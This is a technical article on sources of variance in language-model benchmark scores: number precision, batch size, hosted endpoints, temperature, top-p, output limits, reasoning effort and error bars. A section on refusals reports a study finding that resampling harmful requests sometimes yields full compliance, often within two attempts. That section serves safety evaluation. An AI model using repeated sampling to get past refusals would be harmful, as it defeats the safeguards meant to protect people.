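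How the card splits the sum depends on the batch size, the number of texts it processes together. With few texts, the software may split each sum into more pieces to use the whole card. Different types of card use different routines and block sizes. When several cards share a model, each computes part of a sum, and adding four subtotals can give a different result from adding two.

Batch size can change even when the evaluator changes nothing. A benchmark program sends many questions at once, and the batch shrinks as the shorter answers finish. On a shared server, batch size also depends on how many other people are using the model. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changing batch size as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0. Willison (2025) quotes the company's argument against the usual explanation, which is that parallel processors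 finish in an unpredictable order. Most of a model's operations give exactly the same result when the graphics card repeats them on the same batch. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the company's work, its researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard vLLM and got 80 different texts.

### How a near tie decides the next token

The top-two margin is the gap between the logits of the two most likely next tokens. Suppose the leading token has the logit $z_1$ and the runner-up has $z_2$, and that changing the set-up shifts them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The runner-up overtakes the leader if

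$$\delta_2 - \delta_1 > z_1 - z_2.$$

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this condition for the whole vocabulary. In the paper's tests on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching between BF16 and FP16 (another 16-bit format) typically shifted each logit by about 0.026. Shifts of that size can't reverse the order of two leading logits of 2.0 and 1.5, but if the logits are 2.00 and 1.98, lowering the first by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.02 is enough.

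BF16 can also round two slightly different logits to the same value, turning a narrow lead into a tie. Between 16 and 32, for example, the numbers it can store are 0.125 apart. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs that diverged at one word. In the first run, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the second, they were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have". The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, so a single BF16 rounding step probably changed the word.

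After that, the two runs are continuing different texts, so further differences no longer depend on rounding. The runs may still reach the same answer through different reasoning, or one may follow an approach that fails.

Du and colleagues compared the BF16 and FP16 outputs of the 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 GSM8K questions, and the texts differed in 59 cases. At the first differing token, the two leading logits were exactly equal in 30 of the 59 cases, so the median margin between them was zero. In the texts that stayed the same, the median margin at comparable positions was about 5.9. The errors that had built up in the earlier layers were no larger in the texts that diverged. Small margins are partly to be expected here, since a token can change only where the margin is smaller than the disturbance. The measurements show that ordinary rounding error is enough to change the text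 when the model reaches a near tie.

Reasoning models reach near ties more often. Du and colleagues found that near ties were 1.7 times as common, as a share of all tokens, in distilled DeepSeek models as in instruction-tuned models of the same size. The distilled models' outputs were also 10 to 15 percentage points less likely to match exactly. The distilled models write much longer texts, which gives them more chances to diverge.

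### Twelve set-ups, one set of weights

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this changes benchmark scores. They ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding on two types of graphics card (L40S and A100), with two or four cards and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated all 12 set-ups in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the set-ups, in percentage points.

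| Benchmark and format | Distilled Qwen 7B | Distilled Llama 8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME 2024, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME 2024, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH-500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH-500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH-500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

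The largest figure, a standard deviation of 9.15 points, is almost three AIME questions. The paper's abstract calls this a variation of up to 9%, but the gap between the best and worst scores is larger than the standard deviation. On four L40S cards, changing only the batch size gave three scores with a standard deviation of 13.47 points. On a 30-question test, that requires a gap of at least seven questions, or 23 points, between the best and worst scores. The other three combinations of card type and number gave standard deviations between 3 and 6 points, so much of the 9.15 comes from the runs on four L40S cards.

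The text of nearly every answer changed. In BF16, at least one of the distilled Qwen model's 12 outputs differed from the others on every AIME question. The outputs first differed after 46 tokens on average, compared with 430 in FP16, and in FP32 they were identical on every question. In BF16, the standard deviation of answer length for a single AIME question averaged about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single greedy run of each version is therefore a poor way to measure token inflation.

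Lian and colleagues compared quantisation methods using one greedy answer per question, so hardware and batch effects may explain some of the smaller differences they found on AIME. These effects could account for a loss of two or three questions but not for a loss of seventeen.

FP16 is more consistent than BF16 because it has three more significant binary digits, which makes its rounding steps eight times finer over most of the range that matters. On MATH-500, the probability of the distilled Qwen model's leading token varied between set-ups by about 0.4 percentage points in BF16 and 0.05 in FP16. The variation was slightly larger on A100 cards than on L40S cards and slightly smaller with larger batches. The number of cards had no consistent effect. None of these patterns predicted how much accuracy varied, because accuracy changes only when a near tie between tokens leads to a different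 final answer.

Computing in FP32 doubles the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights at 16 bits and converts each to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, at most 3.4% of outputs differed between set-ups, and it used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Sampling several answers also reduces the variation. Yuan and colleagues tested six set-ups at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The standard deviation of the distilled Qwen model's pass@1 on AIME in BF16 was 1.72 points with 16 answers per question and 0.37 with 64. Random sampling probably accounts for much of this variation. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of it to limited precision, but that is doubtful for AIME, because the standard deviation in FP32 was 1.18 points with 16 answers and 0.74 with 64, and the latter is twice the BF16 figure.

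### Equal scores can hide changed answers

Du and colleagues changed only the number format and kept the graphics card and software the same. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, but 49% to 100% of outputs differed between BF16 and FP16, depending on the model and benchmark. Their main tests capped outputs at 256 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model normally writes.

A flip is a question that a model answers correctly in one configuration and incorrectly in another. On 100 GSM8K questions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Although the scores differed by only one percentage point, 19 questions flipped. The model solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16.

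That figure is probably higher than most evaluators would see, because the researchers used a bare prompt without the chat template the model was trained on. With its own chat template, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 66% and only 2% of its questions flipped. Many differences in wording also don't affect the result. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, only 26.2% of the Qwen model's outputs matched exactly between the two formats, but the pass or fail result was the same on 97.6% of the problems.

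Flips matter when someone compares a quantised copy with its reference question by question. If 12% of questions flip, quantisation may not have caused all of them, because some might also flip when the original model runs on two different cards. Running the original in two set-ups shows how many flips to expect without quantisation. The number format can also differ by accident, because some software for quantised models computes in FP16 while the reference runs in BF16.

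Du and colleagues developed a partial fix that recalculates the final layer, which produces the logits, in FP32 when the top-two margin falls below 0.001. This happened on about 1% of tokens and slowed the model by less than 4%. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the share of identical outputs rose from 41% to 63%. Recalculating at every token was slower and raised the share only to 60%, because it also changed tokens on which the two formats already agreed.

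The repair helps only in some cases. It added 36 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B but nothing for some Qwen models. It stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 and above, so it doesn't work with the large batches normally used to run a benchmark quickly. It added only 1 point when one version used 8-bit floating-point numbers in every layer, because the two versions' inputs to the final layer already differed too much. Someone comparing a heavily quantised copy with its original can't expect this method to remove the numerical noise.

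### Different clusters and different test programs

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics cards. Although each score was an average over several seeds, AIME 2024 scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, and by up to 6 points for the distilled Qwen 7B.

The hardware may not have caused the whole 6-point gap. In another part of the study, the distilled 7B model's scores on single runs had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Averages of ten runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the highest and lowest of five averages would typically differ by 4 to 5 points by chance alone, only a little less than the observed gap. The study gives good reason to distrust small differences between scores from different clusters, but it doesn't establish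 how much the hardware itself changes scores.

They also compared two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, with the same hardware, decoding settings and seeds. Such programs can differ in how they word the prompt, run the model and extract the final answer. Over three runs of AIME 2024, the distilled Qwen 1.5B scored 26.6% with both. S1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. This difference, 20 correct answers out of 90 against 16, could easily be chance. But unlike rounding, a difference in answer extraction can lower a model's score on every run, so averaging won't remove it.

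### Batch-invariant computation

As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab proposed adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Its researchers rewrote the routines for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation (which rescales the numbers between layers) to do this. With the new routines, the 1,000 repetitions that had produced 80 different texts all produced the same one. In one test, the new routines increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

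SGLang, another open-source program for running language models, soon added a similar deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials each. Tests in the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while every test in the deterministic mode produced only one. The average slowdown was 34% with the two faster attention routines. The mode also works at temperatures above zero, because each request can have its own seed. At launch, it supported only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and could split a model across at most two graphics cards.

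vLLM has a setting that turns on batch invariance. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested an early version and found that all the small models it tried still gave different results in different batches, though it didn't test the model that the developers had used. The feature once required cards of the H100 generation or later, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now lists NVIDIA cards with compute capability 8.0 or higher, which includes consumer cards from the RTX 30 series onwards. The tested models it lists include two AWQ copies of Qwen3, an 8-bit Qwen3 thinking model and both gpt-oss models. With several cards, vLLM also combines their subtotals in a fixed order. The developers still describe the feature as beta.

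Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant routines slow everything down, even if only part of the work has to be repeatable. This objection matters less to an evaluator who needs every answer to be repeatable.

Batch invariance makes a run repeatable on one set-up, but the results can still change on another type of GPU. It also doesn't make the score more representative. If a prompt can lead to 80 different texts, fixing the order of addition selects one of them, which may score better or worse than is typical.

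### Hosted models

Evaluators who can't run a model themselves can pay a provider to run it. They send prompts to the provider's endpoint, an internet address that returns the model's output. This is often the cheapest way to test a large open model, but the provider chooses the hardware, the batch size and often the precision.

Many companies may offer the same model. Li, He and colleagues (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026) counted 29 providers on one Chinese platform in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. The providers differed in speed, maximum text length and how they handled errors. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so their study can't show how much these differences affect benchmark scores.

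A provider can also quantise a model without saying so. Users can detect a change by collecting many outputs from the endpoint and from the released weights, then testing whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test and applied it to 31 commercial endpoints in 2024. It flagged 11 as differing from Meta's released weights. Quantisation is one possible reason, but further training or a different set-up could give the same result.

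Differences in precision don't fully explain why gpt-oss-120b scores differently across services. ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites measurements in which Amazon's hosting service scored 6.3 points below the leading provider on GPQA-Diamond and 10% lower on AIME 2025. These scores were fairly steady because they came from 16 and 32 repeats, though the service's reported scores have since risen. OpenAI had already released the model with 4-bit weights, so extra quantisation isn't the obvious explanation. Willison concluded in August 2025 that knowing a host's quantisation may not be enough to predict how well the model will perform.

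After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported unexpected benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these cases came from wrong decoding settings, so Moonshot fixed temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode on its own service. It then found a large gap between its service and another provider's on one benchmark, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread. Moonshot competes with these providers to sell access to its models, and its account doesn't give the size of the gaps.

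Moonshot released a set of checks called the Kimi Vendor Verifier with Kimi K2.6. One check runs AIME 2025 with 32 answers per question and a limit of 98,304 tokens. Moonshot's own service scores 98.4% on it. Moonshot chose this test because long outputs can expose cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each, so it suits providers better than someone with a single card.

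The tool-calling checks address another common fault. A provider's software has to detect when the model calls a tool and convert the call into the right format, and mistakes there can make a sound model fail. Clark (2025) explains in *Provider Variance* that OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, now offers a route limited to those with better tool-calling results.

### Comparing endpoints in 2026

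One of the few public comparisons of endpoints at different precisions is *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, by the blogger collectgarbage. It tested GLM 5.2, an open model that its developer, Z.AI, released in an 8-bit floating-point format. Z.AI's endpoint and two others that served 4-bit versions each attempted 30 hard problems from MATH-500 and AIME three times. Z.AI's endpoint answered correctly in 88 of 90 attempts. The 4-bit endpoints did so in 82 and 85, and their answers were about 6% to 7% longer.

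The comparison favours Z.AI's endpoint, because the blogger had kept only problems that it solved in an earlier attempt. The endpoints may have differed in software as well as precision. Five answers from the 4-bit endpoints reached the 65,536-token limit without giving a result, compared with none from Z.AI's, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Gao and colleagues' test gave stronger evidence of a difference, as it distinguished both 4-bit endpoints from Z.AI's. It did not distinguish the endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which DeepSeek had trained for 4-bit weights.

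One 4-bit endpoint charged the same price per token as Z.AI but cost 40% more per solved problem, almost entirely because two of its answers ran to the limit. The 4-bit GLM endpoints also reported only about 58% of the reasoning tokens they returned, although they billed for the correct total. An evaluator who relied on the reported counts could conclude that a quantised model reasons more briefly when it actually reasons for longer.

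Artificial Analysis now tests endpoints against a copy of the model that it runs itself at the highest recommended precision, which for gpt-oss-120b is the 4-bit format in which OpenAI released the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* defines the score as a percentage of the reference copy's result, averaged over tests of tool use, hard questions and long documents. The hard-question test has 250 questions with ten repeats, and every result has a 95% confidence interval.

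The index uses the largest output limit that each endpoint allows, so a provider can score poorly because its limit cuts answers short, even if its copy of the model is sound. The index also dates each result because providers can change their software or precision at any time. So a score from a hosted endpoint may be impossible to reproduce a month later, even if the evaluator saved every setting.

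## How temperature, top-p and output limits move scores

An evaluator who runs a model on her own hardware controls all the decoding settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much these settings affect scores for nine reasoning models, six with about 1.5 billion parameters and three with about 7 billion. They used MATH-500 and two contests, AIME 2024 and the easier, 40-question AMC 2023. In one sweep they raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and held top-p at 0.9. In the other they raised top-p in the same steps and held the temperature at 0.8. They averaged ten runs per setting on the two contests and three on MATH-500, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

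All nine models come from Qwen2.5 models, and five of the six smallest are further-trained versions of the sixth, the distilled Qwen 1.5B. The results therefore cover closer to four independent models, all small and all from early 2025.

### Temperature

Changing only the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. The best scores tended to come at higher temperatures, where scores also varied more between runs.

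Some of the 15-point gap is noise. The distilled 7B model's AIME score varies so much from run to run that the highest and lowest of eleven ten-run averages would typically differ by about 6 points even if temperature had no effect. The 15-point gap is also the largest among 27 combinations of model and benchmark. Still, scores were better at higher temperatures on all three benchmarks, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone.

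Scores vary less between runs at low temperatures because the runs repeat much of the same text. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but no closer to the score the model would get at the temperature people use. For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues list a published AIME result for s1.1-7B based on 64 answers per question at temperature 0, which are all the same answer apart from rounding effects.

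One recommendation is to tune the temperature separately for each model and then keep it fixed across benchmarks. This is fairer than using one value for every model, but choosing the best value on the same questions used for scoring inflates the result.

### Why greedy decoding can get stuck

Greedy decoding can trap a reasoning model in a loop. Suppose a model finishes checking its answer and is 1.5 times as likely to start another check as to stop. Under greedy decoding, it starts another check, reaches the same choice and never stops. With sampling, it sometimes picks the less likely option and stops.

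Lowering the temperature makes the exit harder to find. If the model is $r$ times as likely to continue as to stop at temperature 1, the ratio at temperature $t$ is $r^{1/t}$, and the average number of passes is

$$1 + r^{1/t}.$$

For $r = 1.5$ this gives:

| Temperature | Chance of another pass | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 66.3% | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 79.4% | 4.9 |
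| 0.1 | 98.3% | 58.7 |
| 0 | 100% | never stops |

The example assumes the odds stay the same on every pass, but they often get worse because language models tend to continue patterns in the text they have already written. Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. A model can therefore get stuck at moderate temperatures too, and a greedy run can escape if the growing text makes a different token the most probable.

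DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, in its instructions for R1 and its distilled models, to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text. In the model cards for its 2025 Qwen3 models, Qwen recommends temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 in thinking mode, and advises against greedy decoding because it can reduce performance and cause endless repetition. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning.

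Greedy decoding (temperature 0) doesn't always have a large measured effect. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) tested whether models call a software tool when they need one and use what it returns. QwQ-32B did both correctly on 75.47% of the 750 tasks that needed a tool at temperature 0, and on 75.60% at an unstated higher temperature, a difference of one task. Answers that broke down into repetition fell from 34 to 22 out of 1,000 at the higher temperature, a change in the expected direction but small enough to be chance.

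This result is compatible with the mathematics sweeps, because Soni limited every output to 1,024 tokens and the tasks mostly required the model to look up a value and report it. Such answers have few points where a different token could change the result, and little room for a loop. Greedy decoding may therefore be reasonable for short tool-use tasks. For mathematics contests, the developers' warnings and the sweeps are both reasons to avoid it, as are Alimaskina and colleagues' tests of 2-bit Qwen3-32B, in which greedy decoding made loops more common.

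### Top-p

Top-p matters only where the model is uncertain. If the leading token has a probability of 95% and top-p is 0.9, the software keeps only that token, so the result is the same as greedy decoding. At top-p 0.3, this happens wherever the leading token has a probability of at least 30%, which covers most of a typical chain of thought. Low top-p values are therefore close to greedy decoding at any temperature.

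A top-p setting close to 1 removes only rare tokens. If these tokens together hold 0.1% of the probability at each step, a chain of 15,000 tokens will contain about 15 of them when top-p is off. Most do no harm, but one might change a sign or a digit.

In the sweeps by Hochlehnert and colleagues, changing top-p moved average scores by up to 8 points. Higher values generally gave better scores without increasing the variation between runs. Since chance alone could produce a range of about 6 points on AIME, the real effect of top-p may be much smaller.

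The temperature and top-p sweeps both start from greedy decoding and include temperature 0.8 with top-p 0.9. If no model's score moved by more than 8 points in the top-p sweep, then switching between these two settings changed no score by much more than 8 points. The rest of the 15-point range in the temperature sweep must come from other temperatures or from chance.

### Output limits

Lowering the output limit reduced accuracy in every group of models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested, including the two distilled Qwen models, OpenThinker-7B and s1.1-7B. The loss varied by model and benchmark, and was largest on problems with long solutions. AIME scores are especially vulnerable to a low limit. In Lian and colleagues' tests, the 16-bit Qwen3-4B averaged 21,300 tokens per AIME question, so a limit of 16,000 would probably have cut off a large share of its answers.

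Raising the output limit will make only some of the cut-off answers correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens, even when the model finished well below the limit. Harder questions need longer solutions, which would produce this pattern by itself, but some answers are also long because the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

A tight output limit can also change which model scores higher. L1-Max is a version of the distilled Qwen 1.5B that its developers trained to write shorter reasoning. With a high limit, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 27.7% for L1-Max and 28.7% for the original on AIME 2024, and 84.7% and 84.9% on MATH-500. Neither difference means much. Under a limit of a few thousand tokens, L1-Max would probably score clearly higher, because it would finish more of its answers. That result would be useful to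 anyone who must work within such a limit, but it wouldn't show that L1-Max is better at mathematics.

The software that runs a model can also limit its output. The context window holds both the prompt and the output, so it caps the chain of thought even if the evaluator sets no output limit. In 2025, Ollama's default window was 4,096 tokens, too short for most AIME solutions. When the window is full, some software stops generating, and some drops the oldest text and continues, which may remove the question.

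Evaluators should also check what the software returns when a model reaches its output limit. In the forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user reports that when they sent more than 100 requests at once, 3–5% looped until they had used the whole output limit, whether it was 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The service then returned the unfinished reasoning as if it were the final answer. A program that searches the reply for a number could mark this text right or wrong by accident. The post doesn't give the temperature, so we can't tell whether a low setting caused the loops.

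### Prompt templates

A chat template wraps the question in markers the model saw in training, such as those that open the user's and assistant's turns. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts: the question with a mathematics instruction inside the template, the question alone inside the template, and the question alone without the template. Models did best with the first. Leaving out the template lowered scores, particularly for models trained to follow instructions. Some base models, which lack this training, may do better without the template.

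The mathematics instruction is to work step by step and put the final answer in a box on the last line. This may improve the solution, and it makes the answer easier for the checking program to find, which can also raise the score. The three-way comparison can't separate these effects, so part of the gain may come from answers that the model was already getting right but the program had missed.

Template faults can do much more damage than a poor choice of temperature. Soni had to exclude the distilled Llama 8B from the main results because a mismatch in the template, or in the step that turns tokens back into text, had filled its output with invalid text. Reading a few answers is enough to catch a fault this obvious, but a slightly wrong template is harder to notice because the model still answers, just less well.

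### What a local run uses when nothing is set

The three most common programs for running open models have different built-in settings. These were their values in 2025:

| Program | Temperature | Top-p | Other filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 0.8 | 0.95 | top-k 40, min-p 0.05 |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.9 | top-k 40 |
| vLLM | 1.0 | 1.0 (off) | none |

Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Min-p removes any token whose probability is below a set fraction, here 5%, of the most probable token's. None of the three programs defaults to greedy decoding or to the temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 that DeepSeek and Qwen recommended for the models above.

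A model's files can override these values. If the developer published a settings file with the weights, vLLM's server uses the values in it. Models from Ollama's library often come with recommended settings too, but a GGUF file imported by hand may not. The same model can therefore run at temperature 0.6 in one program and 0.8 in another, even if the user has set nothing in either.

If a Python script for vLLM creates its own decoding options and sets only the output limit, temperature and top-p go back to 1.0, whatever the developer recommended. An evaluator who compares a 16-bit model in vLLM with a GGUF copy in llama.cpp, and leaves both programs at their defaults, may be measuring a difference in temperature along with the effect of quantisation. The evaluator can avoid this by setting every value explicitly in both programs and turning off the filters that only one of them applies.

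### Refusals at different temperatures

Temperature also affects tests of safety behaviour. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen took the most common label among the five seeds as the verdict and calculated how often fewer answers would have given the same verdict.

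| Temperature | One answer | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

At temperature 1, a single answer gives the wrong label for about one request in ten. The true error rate is probably higher, because the single answer is also one of the five that decide the label it is checked against.

The labelling also adds noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for 154 requests, but the labelling model still gave mixed labels to 9 of them. The rate for Llama was much lower, at 1 in 643. These models wrote at most 512 tokens, so the figures are weak evidence of how stable a refusal is after a long chain of thought.

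High agreement at temperature 0 makes a test repeatable but can hide risk. At least one of the 20 answers complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. For half of these, Larsen estimates that someone who kept asking would need two attempts or fewer on average. A test that uses a single greedy answer can record a refusal even though users at higher temperatures would sometimes get help. Higher temperatures made individual verdicts less stable but did not make the models more compliant on average. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, perhaps because some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to help.

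### Hosted models without a temperature setting

Evaluators can no longer run a temperature sweep on many hosted reasoning models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that this model, a predecessor of the GPT-6 series, accepts temperature and top-p only with reasoning turned off.

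Some services ignore the setting instead of returning an error, so the evaluator may not notice that it has no effect. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests through OpenRouter can still include a temperature for that model, but it has no effect. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the same controls. A log may then record "temperature 0" for a run that used the provider's own value, and a temperature sweep would produce a flat line that could be mistaken for evidence that temperature doesn't matter.

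Fixing the temperature removes one source of disagreement between evaluators, but the answers still vary. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count identical items in increasingly long sequences, and found the length at which each model was no longer right most of the time. They repeated the measurement five times on nine models that offer no temperature control. The standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the measured length, depending on the model. Evaluators can't reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, so they have to average more runs.

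### Reasoning effort and token budget

Hosted models instead offer a reasoning effort setting, which influences how much the model writes before it answers. Claude Opus 5 has five levels, from low to max, and defaults to high. GPT-5.4 also has five, from none to xhigh, but defaults to none. Someone who tests both models at their default settings is therefore comparing a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't reason.

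The effect of reasoning effort on a score depends on the task. On mathematics, it can matter more than any other setting discussed here. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its open model gpt-oss-20b scored about 37% on AIME 2025 at low effort, 72% at medium and 92% at high, using the same 4-bit weights each time. These gaps are far larger than the usual loss from quantising a model to 4 bits, so a comparison of two gpt-oss files is valid only if both ran at the same effort.

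The counting test gives the opposite result. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning turned on and off. The median change in the length the models could count was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Individual models gained or lost a lot. Sixteen models had used up their output budget with reasoning on. Quadrupling the budget let them count a median of about a dozen more items, which raised the median change from zero to one.

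Dai and Fan suggest that written reasoning helps when a model can note an intermediate result and find its place again. When items are identical, the model can't link a note to a particular one. Reasoning improved performance severalfold when the task was to track objects as they moved. Most mathematics and programming problems are closer to this tracking task, so the counting result is a poor guide to AIME, though it does show that more tokens don't help on every task.

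The developers also advise against assuming the highest effort level is best. OpenAI says the right level depends on the type of task, and Anthropic warns that max effort can bring diminishing returns and overthinking on simpler problems.

The same level can also stand for different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and tells developers to retest the levels when they switch. Two scores at "high" can therefore come from different token budgets, and part of the newer model's gain may come from writing more.

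On Claude Opus 5, the output limit covers the reasoning and the answer together, so raising the effort level without raising the limit can lower a score by cutting off more answers. For the two highest effort levels, Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens, about twice the 32,768 that most of the open-model studies used.

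## What a few runs on a small benchmark can show

Even with every setting fixed, a benchmark score depends partly on luck. A model may find the right approach to a hard question in one run and miss it in the next, and the benchmark may happen to contain problems that suit the model. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of differences between runs, but not the effect of the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones.

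### Run luck and question luck

Suppose a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and the score has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Averaging $K$ answers per question divides this variance by $K$, and averaging over $N$ questions further divides it by $N$.

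The questions add a variance of their own. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would have a different average difficulty, and the variance from this is $\text{Var}(p)/N$, where $\text{Var}(p)$ measures how much $p_i$ differs from question to question. The two variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\text{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right),$$

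where E stands for the average over the pool. The number of runs appears only under the run term, so the question term stays the same however often the evaluator repeats the test.

Miller works through a case in which the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $\text{Var}(p)$ is 1/12 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 1/6. For a 30-question AIME this gives the following standard deviations, in percentage points:

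| Runs | From run luck | From question luck | Together | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 | ±17.9 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 | ±12.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 | ±11.3 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | ±10.5 |

Going from one run to ten makes a benchmark score much more reliable, but further runs, up to 64, add very little. Ten runs of 30 questions produce 300 answers, and the average score has a combined standard deviation of 5.8 points. One run of 300 different questions takes the same amount of compute and has a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

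Which column matters depends on the claim. The claim that a model scores 50% on AIME 2024 is subject only to run luck, but the claim that it solves half of all problems at AIME level is also subject to luck in which problems were chosen. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, the distilled Qwen 7B averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025 over ten runs each. Run luck in each average is only about 2 points, so it can't explain the 13-point gap. The 2025 problems may have been harder for this model, or some of the 2024 problems may have been in its training data.

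Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove run luck. In the evenly spread example, suppose each question is true or false and the model answers with a single token. At temperature 0 it gets every question with $p_i$ above one half right and every other question wrong. The run term disappears, but $\text{Var}(p)$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the standard deviation on 30 questions is still 9.1 points. Repeating the test could reduce it to nearly 5.3 points at temperature 1, but has no effect at temperature 0. Greedy decoding can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the $p_i$ are evenly spread from 1/3 to 1.

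The usual 95% margin of 1.96 standard deviations relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Thirty values are often too few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that margins calculated this way are usually much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case, a model solves all 30 questions and the formula gives a margin of zero. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, runs from about 89% to 100%. The problem matters more now that strong models score close to the maximum on AIME.

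### How far scores move between seeds

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the nine models from their temperature and top-p sweeps with 20 seeds each. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. The paper describes this as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the 15 is probably the difference between the best and worst of the 20 seeds, which is typically almost four standard deviations. It is almost certainly too large to be a standard deviation itself. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the variance on that question is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. The standard deviation between runs on AIME 2024's 30 questions therefore can't exceed 9.1 points, as long as the questions are independent. In the paper's ten-seed results, the distilled 1.5B model and the models trained from it have standard deviations of 3.3 to 7.7 points on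 AIME 2024.

They also measured how much averaging over runs helps. Estimates for AIME 2024 were extremely variable with one run, still very variable with two, and much steadier with ten, so they recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks. Ten is not a special threshold, because the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of runs. Ten runs reduce it from 4.8 points to 1.5, and halving that would take 40.

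The paper reports a score of 28.7 ± 4.8 for the distilled 1.5B model, where 4.8 is the spread between single runs, not the uncertainty of the average. That uncertainty is a third of 4.8 if it includes only random variation between runs, and larger than 4.8 if it also includes variation from which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

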